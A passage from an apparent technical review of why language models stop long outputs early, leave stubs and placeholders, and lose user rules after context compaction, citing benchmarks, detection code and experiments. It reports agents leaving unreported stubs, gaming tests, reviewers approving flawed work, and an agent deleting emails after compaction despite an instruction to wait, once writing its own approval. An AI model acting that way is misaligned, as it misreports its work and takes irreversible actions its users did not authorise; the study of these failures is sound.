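| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 1,291 | 55.5% | 6.5% | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 9.3% | 20.7 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 31.6% | 45 |

Accuracy and variation only make sense together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest variation because it stopped after two sections every time. Accuracy alone also misleads because it uses the mean length, so with a target of 20,000 words, one run of 40,000 words and one of none would score 100.

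He and colleagues report that models failed about half the time on requests for up to 50 sections, and that no model completed longer requests as instructed. That summary is broader than their data support. They also say LongWriter-8B accurately met the targets for stories of up to 500 sections, which seems inconsistent with their table, where it produced 45 sections out of 100.

Models did much better on the structured tasks. On a library of 100 Python functions, scored as correct functions divided by required ones, Qwen2.5-7B reached 99.8% and Llama-3.1-8B 92.4%. If those scores follow the stated definition, a model that stopped a novel after ten chapters wrote nearly a hundred working functions. He et al. suggest that a fixed format guides the model. The functions were also short and independent, which makes them easier than forty connected modules, but the shop program is still more like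 this task than like a novel.

Another test required randomly chosen sections to begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword, or follow a given theme. Most models handled up to 50 sections. In the 500-section task, 100 sections carried a constraint, and no model completed more than 40 of them correctly. He et al. interpret this as an inability to follow instructions deep in a long text. Early stopping could also explain it, since a model that wrote only the first 200 sections and followed every constraint in them would also complete about 40 correctly.

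### Whether the prompt was still in the window

Some runs ended with a polite remark, such as "I hope these sections are helpful." He et al. attribute this to "prompt eviction due to context overflow", in which the growing text pushed the instructions out of the context window and the model went back to behaving like an ordinary assistant.

The lengths in the table rule out eviction from the context window for most runs. Apart from LongWriter-8B, every model averaged fewer than 2,000 words, or under 3,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B have windows of 128,000 tokens. Even LongWriter-8B's 6,320 words fill only a small part of such a window. Eviction could happen near the 100,000-word end of the benchmark, but few models wrote that much.

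The published failures are just as hard to explain by the model losing track of the prompt as its output grows. In one, Qwen2.5-7B had to write a 40-day diary. It started a fantasy story instead, and after three short chapters it wrote a question in the user's voice, asking for more detail about the creatures. The output was 313 tokens long and went wrong in its opening lines, when the prompt was still most of the context. In another, the model wrote chapters 1 to 10, skipped to chapter 40, and finished with the closing line the prompt required. The number 40 and the closing line both came from the prompt, so the model still had access to it.

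Randomness is not the main cause of short outputs either. When Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most probable token instead of sampling, it wrote 612 words when asked for 50 sections and 445 when asked for 100. The models that refused Bai's longest requests also wrote less when asked for more.

The wording of a request can greatly change how much a model writes. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24,068 words when asked for a 20,000-word novel with no numbered chapters, about 54 times its output on the 100-section task. GPT-4o mini wrote 447 words for the same request, and LongWriter-8B wrote 502. A model that can write a long text may therefore still stop early on one kind of prompt. VOLTBench's published numbers do not always agree, so the absolute figures need some caution. The main results give Llama-3.1-8B a length accuracy of 1.7% on 100 sections, but a later comparison gives it 48.3% on what appears to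 be the same task.

### Attention before a failure

He and colleagues also looked inside the models. At each step they measured how much attention the newest token paid to the tokens of the prompt that state the constraints, and averaged it over those tokens, all heads and all layers. If $C$ is the set of constraint tokens and $a^{(l,n)}_{t,j}$ is the weight that head $n$ in layer $l$ gives to token $j$ at step $t$, the trace is

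$$\bar\alpha(t) = \frac{1}{L\,N\,|C|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in C} a^{(l,n)}_{t,j},$$

where $L$ is now the number of layers and $N$ the number of heads. In a healthy run the trace has a peak at the start of each section, as if the model were looking up what came next.

Two patterns accompanied failures in tasks with 40 sections. In what He and colleagues call attention collapse, the peaks stop. Qwen2.5-3B produced regular peaks for about 1,500 tokens, then the trace dropped almost to zero and the text became repetitive. In attention instability, the peaks become irregular. Qwen2.5-7B had an unusually high peak around token 750, just before it skipped to the last section.

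He and colleagues present the link between these traces and the failures as a correlation. The failures could have caused the changes in the traces. Peaks occur where a new section starts, so a model stuck in a loop, which starts no sections, would produce no peaks whatever had caused the loop. A model about to write "Chapter 40" has to take the number from the prompt, which might itself produce a peak. The trace also falls as the output grows, because attention is spread over more tokens. With a 100-token prompt and even attention, each prompt token's weight falls to a sixteenth of its starting value by token 1,500. This dilution can't be the full explanation, however, because runs with the decoding fix described next kept sharp peaks through nearly 6,000 tokens.

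### Blocking the end token

The fix, called GLoBo, adjusts the scores of possible next tokens just before the software picks one, without changing the model's weights. Until the last section has begun, it sets the scores of the end token and stock closing phrases to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.

GLoBo also starts each new section. When the current section has reached its target length and the model has just produced a full stop or a line break, GLoBo adds a large bonus to the tokens of the next section's title. If neither appears within a set number of tokens, such as 100, it adds the bonus anyway. In the shop program, GLoBo would push the model to write the heading of module 23 after about 400 tokens of module 22.

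On the 100-section task, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 15,651 words and 88 sections with GLoBo, compared with 445 words and about 10 sections without it. He et al. state in their abstract that the method raises the base model's output by 148% and cuts its variation by 69%, but those percentages match a comparison with LongWriter-8B, not the base model. GLoBo made the base model's output 35 times as long but lowered its variation only from 17.0% to 14.0%. It also slowed generation from 20.4 to 18.2 tokens per second.

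Enforcing length and the number of sections in software certainly restores both, and there is some evidence that it also restores the other constraints. The share of three-word sequences that repeated earlier ones fell from 69% to 4%, so the added text was not the most obvious kind of padding. Three human raters who did not know which model had written which text gave an average score of 8.4 out of 10 for following instructions, up from 5.2. The attention peaks also returned at all 40 section titles, so a forced title may lead the model to attend to the prompt again.

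None of these results measure whether the section that needed a certain keyword contained it. The judge's quality score for free writing was 86.7% both with and without GLoBo. In the shop program, the method would make it much harder for the model to skip module 23 or stop after module 31, but it would not directly prevent the model from storing a price as `12.50`. A model that cannot end its reply could also write a stub under every heading, and the count would still be forty. The method also needs software that knows the titles and rough lengths in advance and can change the token scores, which a person using a chat application cannot do.

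Forcing a model to continue degrades its text by an amount that depends on the model. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tests both forced writing and a gentler method, which lets the model stop at any point and then sends it the message "Continue." The gentler method is closer to ordinary use and needs no access to token scores. At a temperature of 1, six newer models looped less in forced texts than a group of ten others.

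### Output length in 2026

The models in VOLTBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and most have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Newer models write much more. Rajendhran and colleagues asked models from 2026 for stories of various lengths, 30 in each length range, and divided the number of words written by the number requested, so 1.00 is an exact match.

| Model | 1,000–2,000 words | 3,000–4,000 | 6,000–8,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
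|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.26 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Models are no longer capped at 2,000 words, but some still fall far short when the request is long. The test itself may have caused part of Gemini's shortfall, because it limited the commercial models to 16,384 output tokens. A 12,000-word story uses nearly all of that, and any reasoning that counted towards the limit would leave less room.

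Writing to the requested length can also make a story less consistent. The Gemma models kept their stories the most consistent as the requested length grew, but did so by writing short ones. Qwen3.5-9B stayed much closer to the requested length, and its incoherence penalty rose by 72% from the shortest requests to the longest.

Models are still unreliable at writing about 10,000 words in a single attempt. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked for stories of that length in one reply and accepted any within 20% of the target. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed on 21% of first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 74%. The 16,000-token shop program is somewhat longer than these stories, though its numbered modules may help a model keep going.

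The newest models may write too much instead. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, limited briefs to 3,000 words. Claude Opus 5 went over the limit in 27 of 30 briefs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 30, but GPT-6 Astra stayed under it in all 50. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words with the limit and 7,084 without it. Setting its reasoning effort to low or high changed the length by only a few percent.

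Claude Fable 5.1 went over the limit in 39 of 50 briefs. Anthropic's content filter, which blocks text it classifies as unsafe, cut off nine of the model's briefs. The shortest brief was 101 words long. To a user, a reply cut off by a filter can look much like one where the model stopped early on its own.

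## Placeholders and stubs in place of finished work

A program can have all forty module headings and still have placeholders under some of them. These placeholders often run, as `issue_refund` does in the shop program.

### The forms

| Form | Example | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Elided code | `# ... rest of checkout unchanged ...` | A note that sounds helpful |
| Empty function | `def ship_order(order_id): pass` | A program that runs and ships nothing |
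| Hard-coded or mock data | `def stock_level(item_id): return 25` | A plausible number for every product |
| Blank template field | `Expected behavior:` with nothing after it | A file with all the right headings |
| Summary instead of a full list | "Records 238 to 296 are duplicates" | Something that reads like a result |

The summary in the last row comes from a real job. A developer writing for O'Reilly had Claude Haiku 4.5 index about 18,000 records of old chats and asked for one line per record, duplicates included. In one session, the model wrote a single note covering 59 records instead of a line for each.

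Omitting unchanged code does no harm when a person reads the output and merges the change by hand. But a coding tool may paste the model's text straight into a file, replacing the omitted code with a placeholder comment. Some placeholders cause errors that make them easy to notice. Aider (2024), an open-source coding assistant, gives the example of a function containing only the comment "implement method here". Python can't run a file with such a function because a comment does not count as a function body. Adding `pass` or `return True` removes the error, but the function is still unimplemented.

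### The "laziness" complaints of 2023 and 2024

By late 2023, users had complained for months that GPT-4 was getting worse, and many now called it lazy. Digital Trends reproduced a 28 November post from a user who had asked for a table and got only its first three lines. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* that OpenAI's best models were refusing some requests or telling users how to finish the job themselves. OpenAI (2023) replied on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the behaviour was not intentional. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, the company thought that any differences might be subtle and affect only some prompts. These reports do not establish whether the November version was lazier than the one before it.

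*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark that Paul Gauthier, the developer of Aider, built to provoke models into leaving placeholders. Each of its 89 tasks asks the model to move one long method out of a large class, taken from a popular Python project, and into a standalone function. The model has to retype the whole method, which gives it an opportunity to write "include original method body" instead.

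Gauthier compared two formats for returning the edit. In Aider's older format, the model writes a block of existing lines followed by their replacements. The other is the unified diff, the format that the version-control program git prints, in which a plus or minus sign marks each added or deleted line.

| Model | Tasks passed, older format | Tasks passed, unified diff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 26% | 59% |
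| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 20% | 61% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote lazy comments in 12 tasks with the older format and 4 with diffs, which is the "3X" in the title. The pass rate also reflects other problems, since Turbo failed about 71 tasks with the older format and only 12 of those contained a lazy comment. Switching to diffs added about 36 passes but removed only 8 lazy comments, so most of the gain must have had other causes, perhaps edits that now applied cleanly or fewer unmarked omissions.

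The figures also partly support the users' complaints. Of the 89 files, 28% were too large for the June model's 8,000-token window, so it could not pass those tasks. On the files that fit, its scores work out to 36% with the older format and 82% with diffs, well above Turbo's results on the whole set. But these files were smaller and probably easier.

In January 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo intended to "reduce cases of 'laziness'". Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that, on Aider's benchmark, the new model did better than the November one with the older edit format but worse with diffs. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*).

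Gauthier's *Refactoring leaderboard*, last updated in April 2025, lists later scores. The January preview passed 33.7% of the tasks and the April 2024 release 34.1%, both with diffs. The leaderboard lists the November preview at 50.6% instead of the earlier 61%, without explaining the difference. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 64.0%, and the October version passed 92.1%. Whatever caused the habit, model makers could largely train it away on this kind of task within a year.

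### Elision without a long context

Each Aider task is a single request about one file, with no earlier conversation. At least 72% of the files fitted in 8,000 tokens, about a sixteenth of GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token window, so neither a full window nor a long history can explain the omitted code. Changing the edit format removed two thirds of the lazy comments, even though the source files were as long as before.

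GPT-4 Turbo seems to leave out code more often when it has more to write. On Aider's standard set of 133 small exercises, most of which need a few dozen lines, it left out code on two or three, and these were the ones with the most code. On the refactoring tasks it did so on 12 of 89. The refactoring tasks also differ in that the model copies text already in the file, so a reader could find the missing part there. This suggests that the model tends to leave out what a reader already has.

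Models may have learned to leave placeholders from programmers' answers to questions online, which usually show only the lines that change. Gauthier's explanation of the diff result fits this. Diffs are normally input for a program, so GPT-4 may have written them as data rather than as a message to a person. Training data is a reasonable guess for the source of the habit, and it has some indirect support from LongWriter, where longer training examples led to longer outputs. But Gauthier changed only the format of the request, so the experiment does not show what in the training data produced the habit.

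A simpler explanation is that chat models tend to give short replies. Ma and Liu tripled the length of GPT-4o's essay by asking for as much detail as possible, so the tendency exists and a prompt can change it. Prompts did much less to stop models from omitting code. Gauthier told GPT-4 Turbo to be tireless and diligent, but this came nowhere near the improvement from using diffs. "Emotional appeals" that were popular at the time, such as saying that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000, lowered the score with both formats. In the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT outright refusing to do what I ask it*, a user says that ChatGPT put placeholders into refactored code even though the prompt explicitly banned them.

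The same user suspected that a hidden token limit had pushed the ban out of the conversation. This is possible, since chat applications do remove old text, but confirming it would require seeing the model's actual input. When asked, ChatGPT replied that it lacked the capability to use placeholders intentionally, but it had no access to the process that had produced them. A model's explanation of why it wrote a stub is newly generated text and is weak evidence of the cause.

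Sometimes a model writes a stub because it lacks something it needs. An agent without an account at the card processor cannot issue a real refund, but it can write a refund function that returns `True` and finish the rest of the shop. The stub is sensible if the agent reports it at the end. This cause is the easiest to check, because the developer can supply the missing account or file and run the task again.

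### Blank bug reports with the data at hand

In 2026 the O'Reilly developer encountered unfinished bug reports from an agent following the Quality Playbook, an open-source set of instructions for coding agents. The playbook has the agent look for bugs in a program, list them in `BUGS.md`, and write a separate report on each one. The agent created all the reports, but they were templates with the bug-specific fields left blank, even though the prompt explained how to fill them in. The session had not yet gone through compaction, and intermediate files showed that the agent had read and reasoned about the material in earlier phases.

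A new instruction fixed the problem by requiring the agent to reread each bug's entry in `BUGS.md` before writing its report and to copy seven named fields into the report. The instruction included the warning "Do not paraphrase from memory."

O'Reilly blames the U-shaped "lost in the middle" pattern, citing Liu, Lin and colleagues; Wu, Wang and colleagues; and Chowdhury. But the fix repeated a rule next to where it was used, put a fresh copy of the data at the end of the context, named the fields, and forbade paraphrase. Any one of these changes could have been enough. The article doesn't describe any run that varied the position of `BUGS.md`.

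Some details count against the explanation. The agent had just written `BUGS.md`, so its contents should have been near the recent end of the context, where the U-shape predicts good recall. The article also says that each phase of the playbook has its own short context, with almost no middle. If that design was already in place, the file would not have been in the context of the phase that wrote the reports just because an earlier phase had read it, and the agent might have lacked the data. The article does not say whether the blank reports came before or after the change to separate phases.

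A small experiment would settle this. The developer could restore the faulty prompt and log the model's exact input to confirm that it contains the bug entries. One set of runs would then add only the repeated rule, and another would add only the fresh read. If the repeated rule works alone, the model could use the data where they were but had failed to apply the instruction. If only the fresh read works, position or distance becomes a more likely cause, and moving `BUGS.md` within an otherwise identical context would test that directly.

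### Wrapping up near a limit that is not there

A model may also cut corners because it predicts that it will run out of room. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, called this "context anxiety" in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). As Sonnet 4.5 neared what it estimated to be the end of its context window, it summarised its progress, took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete, even when plenty of room remained. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise.

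Cognition found that a reminder at the start of the conversation was not enough to prevent the behaviour and had to add another at the end. Enabling the model's optional million-token window while capping sessions at 200,000 tokens worked better. The sessions were no longer than before, but the model stopped taking shortcuts. Cognition published no figures, but the result is evidence against text length as the cause, because the larger window raised the model's estimate of its limit and left the real limit unchanged.

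Anthropic saw context anxiety in Sonnet 4.5 too, while building a harness for long coding jobs. Summarising the history in place did not stop it, so the harness cleared the context and started a fresh agent with written notes. The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later described the resets as "dead weight". Context anxiety was therefore specific to one generation of models, although another model could acquire it in training.

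Claude Opus 4.6 still left stubs when Anthropic had it build a music production program for the browser, a job that took about four hours and cost $124. The model worked coherently for more than two hours and planned and tested its work before handing it over. A second model then reviewed the program and found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, though the specification asked for both. After a round of fixes, the record button still toggled without capturing sound. Anthropic's engineer concluded that the builder was still liable to "miss details or stub features" when it worked alone.

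### Giving up on a search

The most careful evidence that long contexts lead to unfinished work comes from web search, where the placeholder is an answer such as "unable to determine". In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (June 2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues gave four open models questions that take dozens of searches, such as the serial number of a particular aircraft. Each agent had up to 100 turns of searching and reading. A judge model sorted the runs into four outcomes: a confident answer, an answer the agent described as uncertain in its reasoning, giving up, and no answer because the run hit a limit. The judge agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of 300 runs.

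On 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, Qwen3.5-397B gave up or returned an uncertain wrong answer in 53.4% of its runs, and GLM-4.7 did so in 58.2%. None of these runs hit a limit. The average run used 57,800 tokens of Qwen's 256,000-token window and 67,100 of GLM-4.7's window of about 200,000. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) had traced the problems with popular search frameworks mainly to context limits, including full windows, but in this newer experiment the average run left most of the window empty.

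The longer a run became, the more often it ended this way. Length and difficulty go together here, because an agent stops searching once it finds the answer, so long runs are mostly the ones going badly. Xia and colleagues tried to separate the two. They ran each question five times and looked at the questions a model answered correctly at least four times. Even there, the failures were often cases of giving up or of uncertain answers, so the model had stopped short on questions it was able to answer. They also had a judge mark each step as progress or as a fruitless attempt. Among GLM-4.7 runs of similar length, those with more fruitless steps generally ended badly more often, as did the longer runs among those with a similar share of fruitless steps.

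In the pruning experiments, the software deleted one kind of older material from the agent's context at every step and kept the latest three turns in full.

| Deleted from older turns | Qwen's average context on BrowseComp | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57,800 tokens | Gave up or answered wrongly with doubt in 53.4% of runs |
| Search results and pages | 20,700 tokens | Did so less often and took nearly twice as many turns |
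| The model's own reasoning | 71,700 tokens | Did so less often overall, despite the longer context |
| Everything | 7,900 tokens | Almost never did so, but many runs ended with no answer |

In the third row, the context grew but the model gave up less often, so length alone cannot be the cause. The content of the deleted reasoning, presumably a record of failed ideas, made giving up more likely. When everything is deleted, the agent cannot see what it has already tried and keeps searching until it reaches the turn limit.

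When the software deleted only the old search results, Qwen's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 35.0% to 43.8%. Telling the agent to continue, up to twice per run, barely changed how often GLM-4.7 gave up or gave a wrong answer while expressing doubt (58.2% to 57.8%). The context still held the failed attempts that the model had just reacted to.

Xia and colleagues left out commercial models, whose reasoning is usually encrypted, and warn that the results may not carry over to software development. If the results do carry over, a shop session full of failed test runs would be more likely to end in a stubbed refund function than a smooth session of the same length. A developer could test this by deleting the failed attempts from a copy of the session, then continuing both the copy and the original.

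### Searching the text and the syntax tree

The easiest way to find placeholders is to search the output for their usual wording, such as "TODO", "unchanged", "implement", "remaining", or three dots inside a comment. A script can also check that every required field in a template has something after its label, or count the entries in a list. The O'Reilly developer found the missing 59 lines because each new session had to compare its recorded position with the last line written to the file.

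Word searches raise false alarms. A web form has a legitimate attribute called `placeholder`, and a TODO may have been in the file for years. Counting only words that a change has added avoids the second problem. Andre Hora and Romain Robbes did this in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) to find mocks, the stand-ins for real components that programmers use in tests. They searched for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and kept only names that a change had added, not moved. They report that in a hand check of 100 flagged changes, 94 did add mocks. That figure measures false alarms, not how many mocks the search missed because their names lacked such words. A word search would also miss a stub like `issue_refund` if it had no comment.

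A syntax tree catches that one. The parser turns each function into a tree of statements and discards the comments, so a short script can look for functions that contain almost nothing:

```python
import ast

def looks_like_stub(fn):
    body = [s for s in fn.body
            if not isinstance(s, ast.Pass)
            and not (isinstance(s, ast.Expr)
                     and isinstance(s.value, ast.Constant))]
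    if not body:
        return True
    s = body[0]
    return len(body) == 1 and (
        isinstance(s, ast.Raise)
        or (isinstance(s, ast.Return)
            and (s.value is None or isinstance(s.value, ast.Constant))))
```

The script first removes `pass` statements, descriptive strings and bare dots. It flags the function if nothing remains, or if only an error or a fixed return value remains. In the shop program it would flag `issue_refund`, `ship_order` and `stock_level`. It would also flag functions that are short for good reason, such as one reporting that a country charges no sales tax.

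The stubs that the script misses are more worrying. The shop specification requires every function to validate its input, so a stubbed refund function might reject negative amounts and then return `True` without issuing a refund. The script misses this stub because it has two statements. Stubs are therefore harder to find this way when the model follows the other constraints better.

Gauthier's benchmark uses a stricter check. The moved function must have about as many nodes in its syntax tree as the original method, and the class must shrink by about the same number. This catches omitted code regardless of how the placeholder comment is worded, but it requires an original to compare with. For a new program, a rough substitute is to compare the modules' node counts with each other. If 39 modules have several hundred nodes each and the refund module has 30, someone should read the refund module.

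### Tests that stay hidden

The natural next step is to run the program against tests, but if the agent writes the tests, they may have the same gap as the code. For the refund stub, a model could easily write a test that calls the function and checks that it returns `True`.

Mocks can let unfinished code pass its tests. If a test of the refund module replaces the payment service with a mock that always reports success, the test passes whether or not the module could ever reach a bank. Mocks also have legitimate uses, especially when the real service is slow or unavailable, so their number is only a hint of unfinished work. Hora and Robbes counted them in 1.2 million commits, or saved sets of changes, made to 2,168 projects in 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. In projects where agents were especially active,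 the figures were 36% and 28%. Agents also changed tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% of the others. The other commits may include code that people wrote with AI help but did not label.

A mock can also misrepresent the thing it replaces. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed the mocks from 165 sets of tests for real Java and Python projects and asked models to rewrite the mocks. They use "stub" in the testers' sense, meaning the part of a mock that specifies its replies. For example, a stub might make a mock bank connection time out once and then approve the payment. Their program compared each rewritten stub with the reference using syntax trees and counted it as correct only if the receiving object, method, arguments and reply all matched.

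On the Python tasks, three coding agents, all running DeepSeek-v4-pro, passed 86% of the test cases on average. Their stubs scored only 49 out of 100 for fidelity, which combines the share of their stubs that matched the reference with the share of the reference's stubs they reproduced. A test can therefore pass with a stub that behaves differently from the developers' version. Some mismatches may be harmless, since exact matching also rejects different but equally valid replies. The stubs may have been wrong because the testers had deliberately removed the code of the real dependencies, so the agents had to infer how these behave. Raising the time limit from one minute to ten helped the agents produce working tests, up to a point, but did not improve fidelity.

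Gaming a test is a different fault from leaving a stub. A stub leaves the work undone whatever the tests contain. An agent that games a test writes code to pass that particular test, or edits the test until it passes. If the test refunds order 1001, for example, the function checks for order 1001 and returns the expected receipt. The line `return True` could be either fault, and only the agent's reasoning or the sequence of its edits can show which. The difference affects the remedy, because pointing out a stub may get the function finished, while an agent that games tests can game a new test the same way.

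Hidden tests guard against both placeholders and stubs. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a description of a product, the exact interface it must offer, an empty folder, and two hours to build the whole thing. The 17 tasks come from real open-source projects, such as a parser for a configuration format and a library of navigation filters. After the agent submits its work, the testing software copies it to a separate machine without network access and runs tests that the agent has never seen. A task counts as solved if every test passes. To check the tests, Yang and colleagues required them to accept a working reference version and reject versions with deliberate defects or forbidden shortcuts.

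GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, solved 15 of the 17 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in the OpenCode harness. At the other end of the 18 pairings of model and harness, two solved a single task each. Of all 306 runs, 172 failed, and they failed in quite different ways:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Submitted, passed at least 90% of the hidden tests | 95 |
| Submitted, passed less than 90% | 26 |
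| Hit the two-hour limit | 28 |
| Ended without submitting anything | 19 |
| Reasoning reached the token limit, or the tests were interrupted | 4 |

The 95 near misses are the runs most likely to be mistaken for finished work. GPT-6 Astra's two failed runs passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Two failed tests could result from one stubbed feature or from two small bugs in complete code. Yang and colleagues did not trace individual failures to their causes, so the table does not show how many of these programs contained a stub. The 19 runs without a submission belong with the outputs that stop early. Each pairing had one run per task, and the first 11 tasks come from well-known projects that the models have probably seen in training, which may have raised the scores.

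Hidden tests catch only the problems their writers thought to check for, and a test that checks for something the specification never mentioned can reject good work. They also take a lot of work, because someone has to write them before the agent begins. None of the three studies varied the length of the context. Zero2Repo's runs differ in length only because the agents worked differently, Ning and colleagues varied the time limit, and Hora and Robbes counted commits without looking at the sessions behind them. The studies can show how often certain kinds of incomplete or doubtful work occur, but not whether long sessions make them more frequent.

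### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer can notice a button that does nothing even if nobody wrote a test for it. The weakest form of review is asking the model that did the work to check it. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own output confidently even when a person would call it mediocre, and Kruthof's models were no better at checking their own proposals. Anthropic's harness therefore uses a separate model, which opens the finished application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and checks it against criteria that it and the coding model agreed on before any coding. One part of a game-making program had 27 such criteria.

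The reviewer had to be tuned first. In early runs it found real problems, then reasoned that they did not matter and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults in less obvious features. An engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for verdicts they disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions. It still missed some bugs in deeply nested features. Claude also cannot hear, which limited its feedback on a music program.

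Reviewers do better on narrow questions, such as which of four kinds of ending a search run had. The judge model in that study almost always agreed with people on this. Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times, used the labels to discard runs that ended in giving up or in an uncertain answer, and chose the final answer from the rest. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.9 points on average across the three benchmarks, depending on the model and the method of choosing. The judge did not need to know the correct answer, because the model's last stretch of reasoning already showed that it had not found one. For the shop program, a second model could similarly check the agent's reasoning and closing message for admissions such as "for now" or "in a real system", then open each function they refer to. It would still miss any stub that the agent never mentioned.

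## Replacing the history with a summary

The shop program and its specification fill only 16,800 tokens, but an agent that writes the program also accumulates test logs, copies of files it has reread, and its own reasoning. After many rounds of fixes, the session can exceed any context window. Most harnesses then compact the history into a summary, and the rule about cents survives only if the summary includes it.

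### From trigger to restart

Compaction usually starts when the history reaches a set length. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90% to 95% of the context window. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 90% by default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. For Claude models on Amazon's cloud, AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. Some harnesses instead compact after a fixed number of turns. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises both approaches because waiting until the window is nearly full leaves stale and mistaken text in the context for many steps, while a fixed interval can interrupt the agent during a subtask and delete information it was using.

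When compaction is triggered, the harness sends the model the whole history, followed by an instruction to summarise it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two such instructions. Anthropic's is to record anything helpful for continuing the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and it doesn't mention the user's rules. The one in Pi, an open-source coding-agent harness, prescribes a fixed set of headings, including one for constraints and preferences.

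The harness then builds a new context from the system prompt and the summary, and may also keep some recent text word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option to keep the last few turns and summarise only the older ones, and it advises developers to write their own prompt if the default summary drops something they need. OpenAI's interface returns the user's messages along with a compacted item, which according to OpenAI's *Compaction* is not meant for people to interpret. The item is encrypted, so a developer cannot read it to check which of the agent's decisions it includes.

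Finally, the agent restarts with a message telling it to continue. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) reports that Claude Code also tells the agent that the summary may be out of date, that the most recent messages are verbatim, and where to find the full transcript. In a long session the cycle repeats, and the model writes each new summary partly from the previous one. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex warns users that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

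Summaries stay short even when the history is long. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of about 100,000 tokens shrank to an average of 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model and prompt. The shop specification alone is 800 tokens, so a summary of that size could hold the specification or the state of the work, but hardly both. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models inputs of 2,000 to 96,000 tokens. Over that 48-fold increase in input, the summaries grew only about threefold, and asking for a "very detailed" summary barely changed their length.

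Summaries of long histories also vary from one attempt to the next. Cim and colleagues had each model summarise the same text ten times. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the standard deviation of the summary's length was 20% of the mean with 4,000 tokens of input and 69% with 96,000. The content also varied more with the longer input, so two runs of the same shop session could easily differ in which rules they carry forward.

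### Thirty mailboxes

In February 2026 an AI alignment director at Meta reported that an agent had started deleting emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after compaction. Wang and colleagues built an experiment to resemble this incident. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and tools for listing, reading and deleting them. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using Pi's prompt. From then on the user sent only messages such as "Keep going."

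| | Before compaction | After compaction | After compaction, with the instruction repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an unauthorised deletion | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

The testers continued each of 20 histories with five different phrases, so the 100 sessions contain only 20 separate summaries. The instruction survived in 25 sessions. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 with it (8%), which is strong evidence that losing the instruction mattered.

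Repeating the instruction after compaction did not bring deletions back to zero. In one published example, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails. An instruction to wait then conflicts with a task description that calls for action. In one failure, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step.

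### How 17% comes about

Wang and colleagues use the term "side constraint" for an instruction that governs how the model does a task, without changing the task itself, and stays in force across later turns. They wrote 15 of these, such as "use metric units", "never include my name", and "always search the web before answering". They added one at a time to the first user message of a long history, then compacted the history. GPT-5.4 judged whether the compacted history still contained the constraint, and agreed with a human on all 50 cases that the human checked.

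The histories came from sessions of an agent using tools, single long research sessions, and chats between people and ChatGPT. To reach 100,000 tokens, the testers joined about seven of the tool sessions or 128 of the chats. The table shows how often the constraint survived.

| Method | Tool sessions | Research sessions | Joined chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
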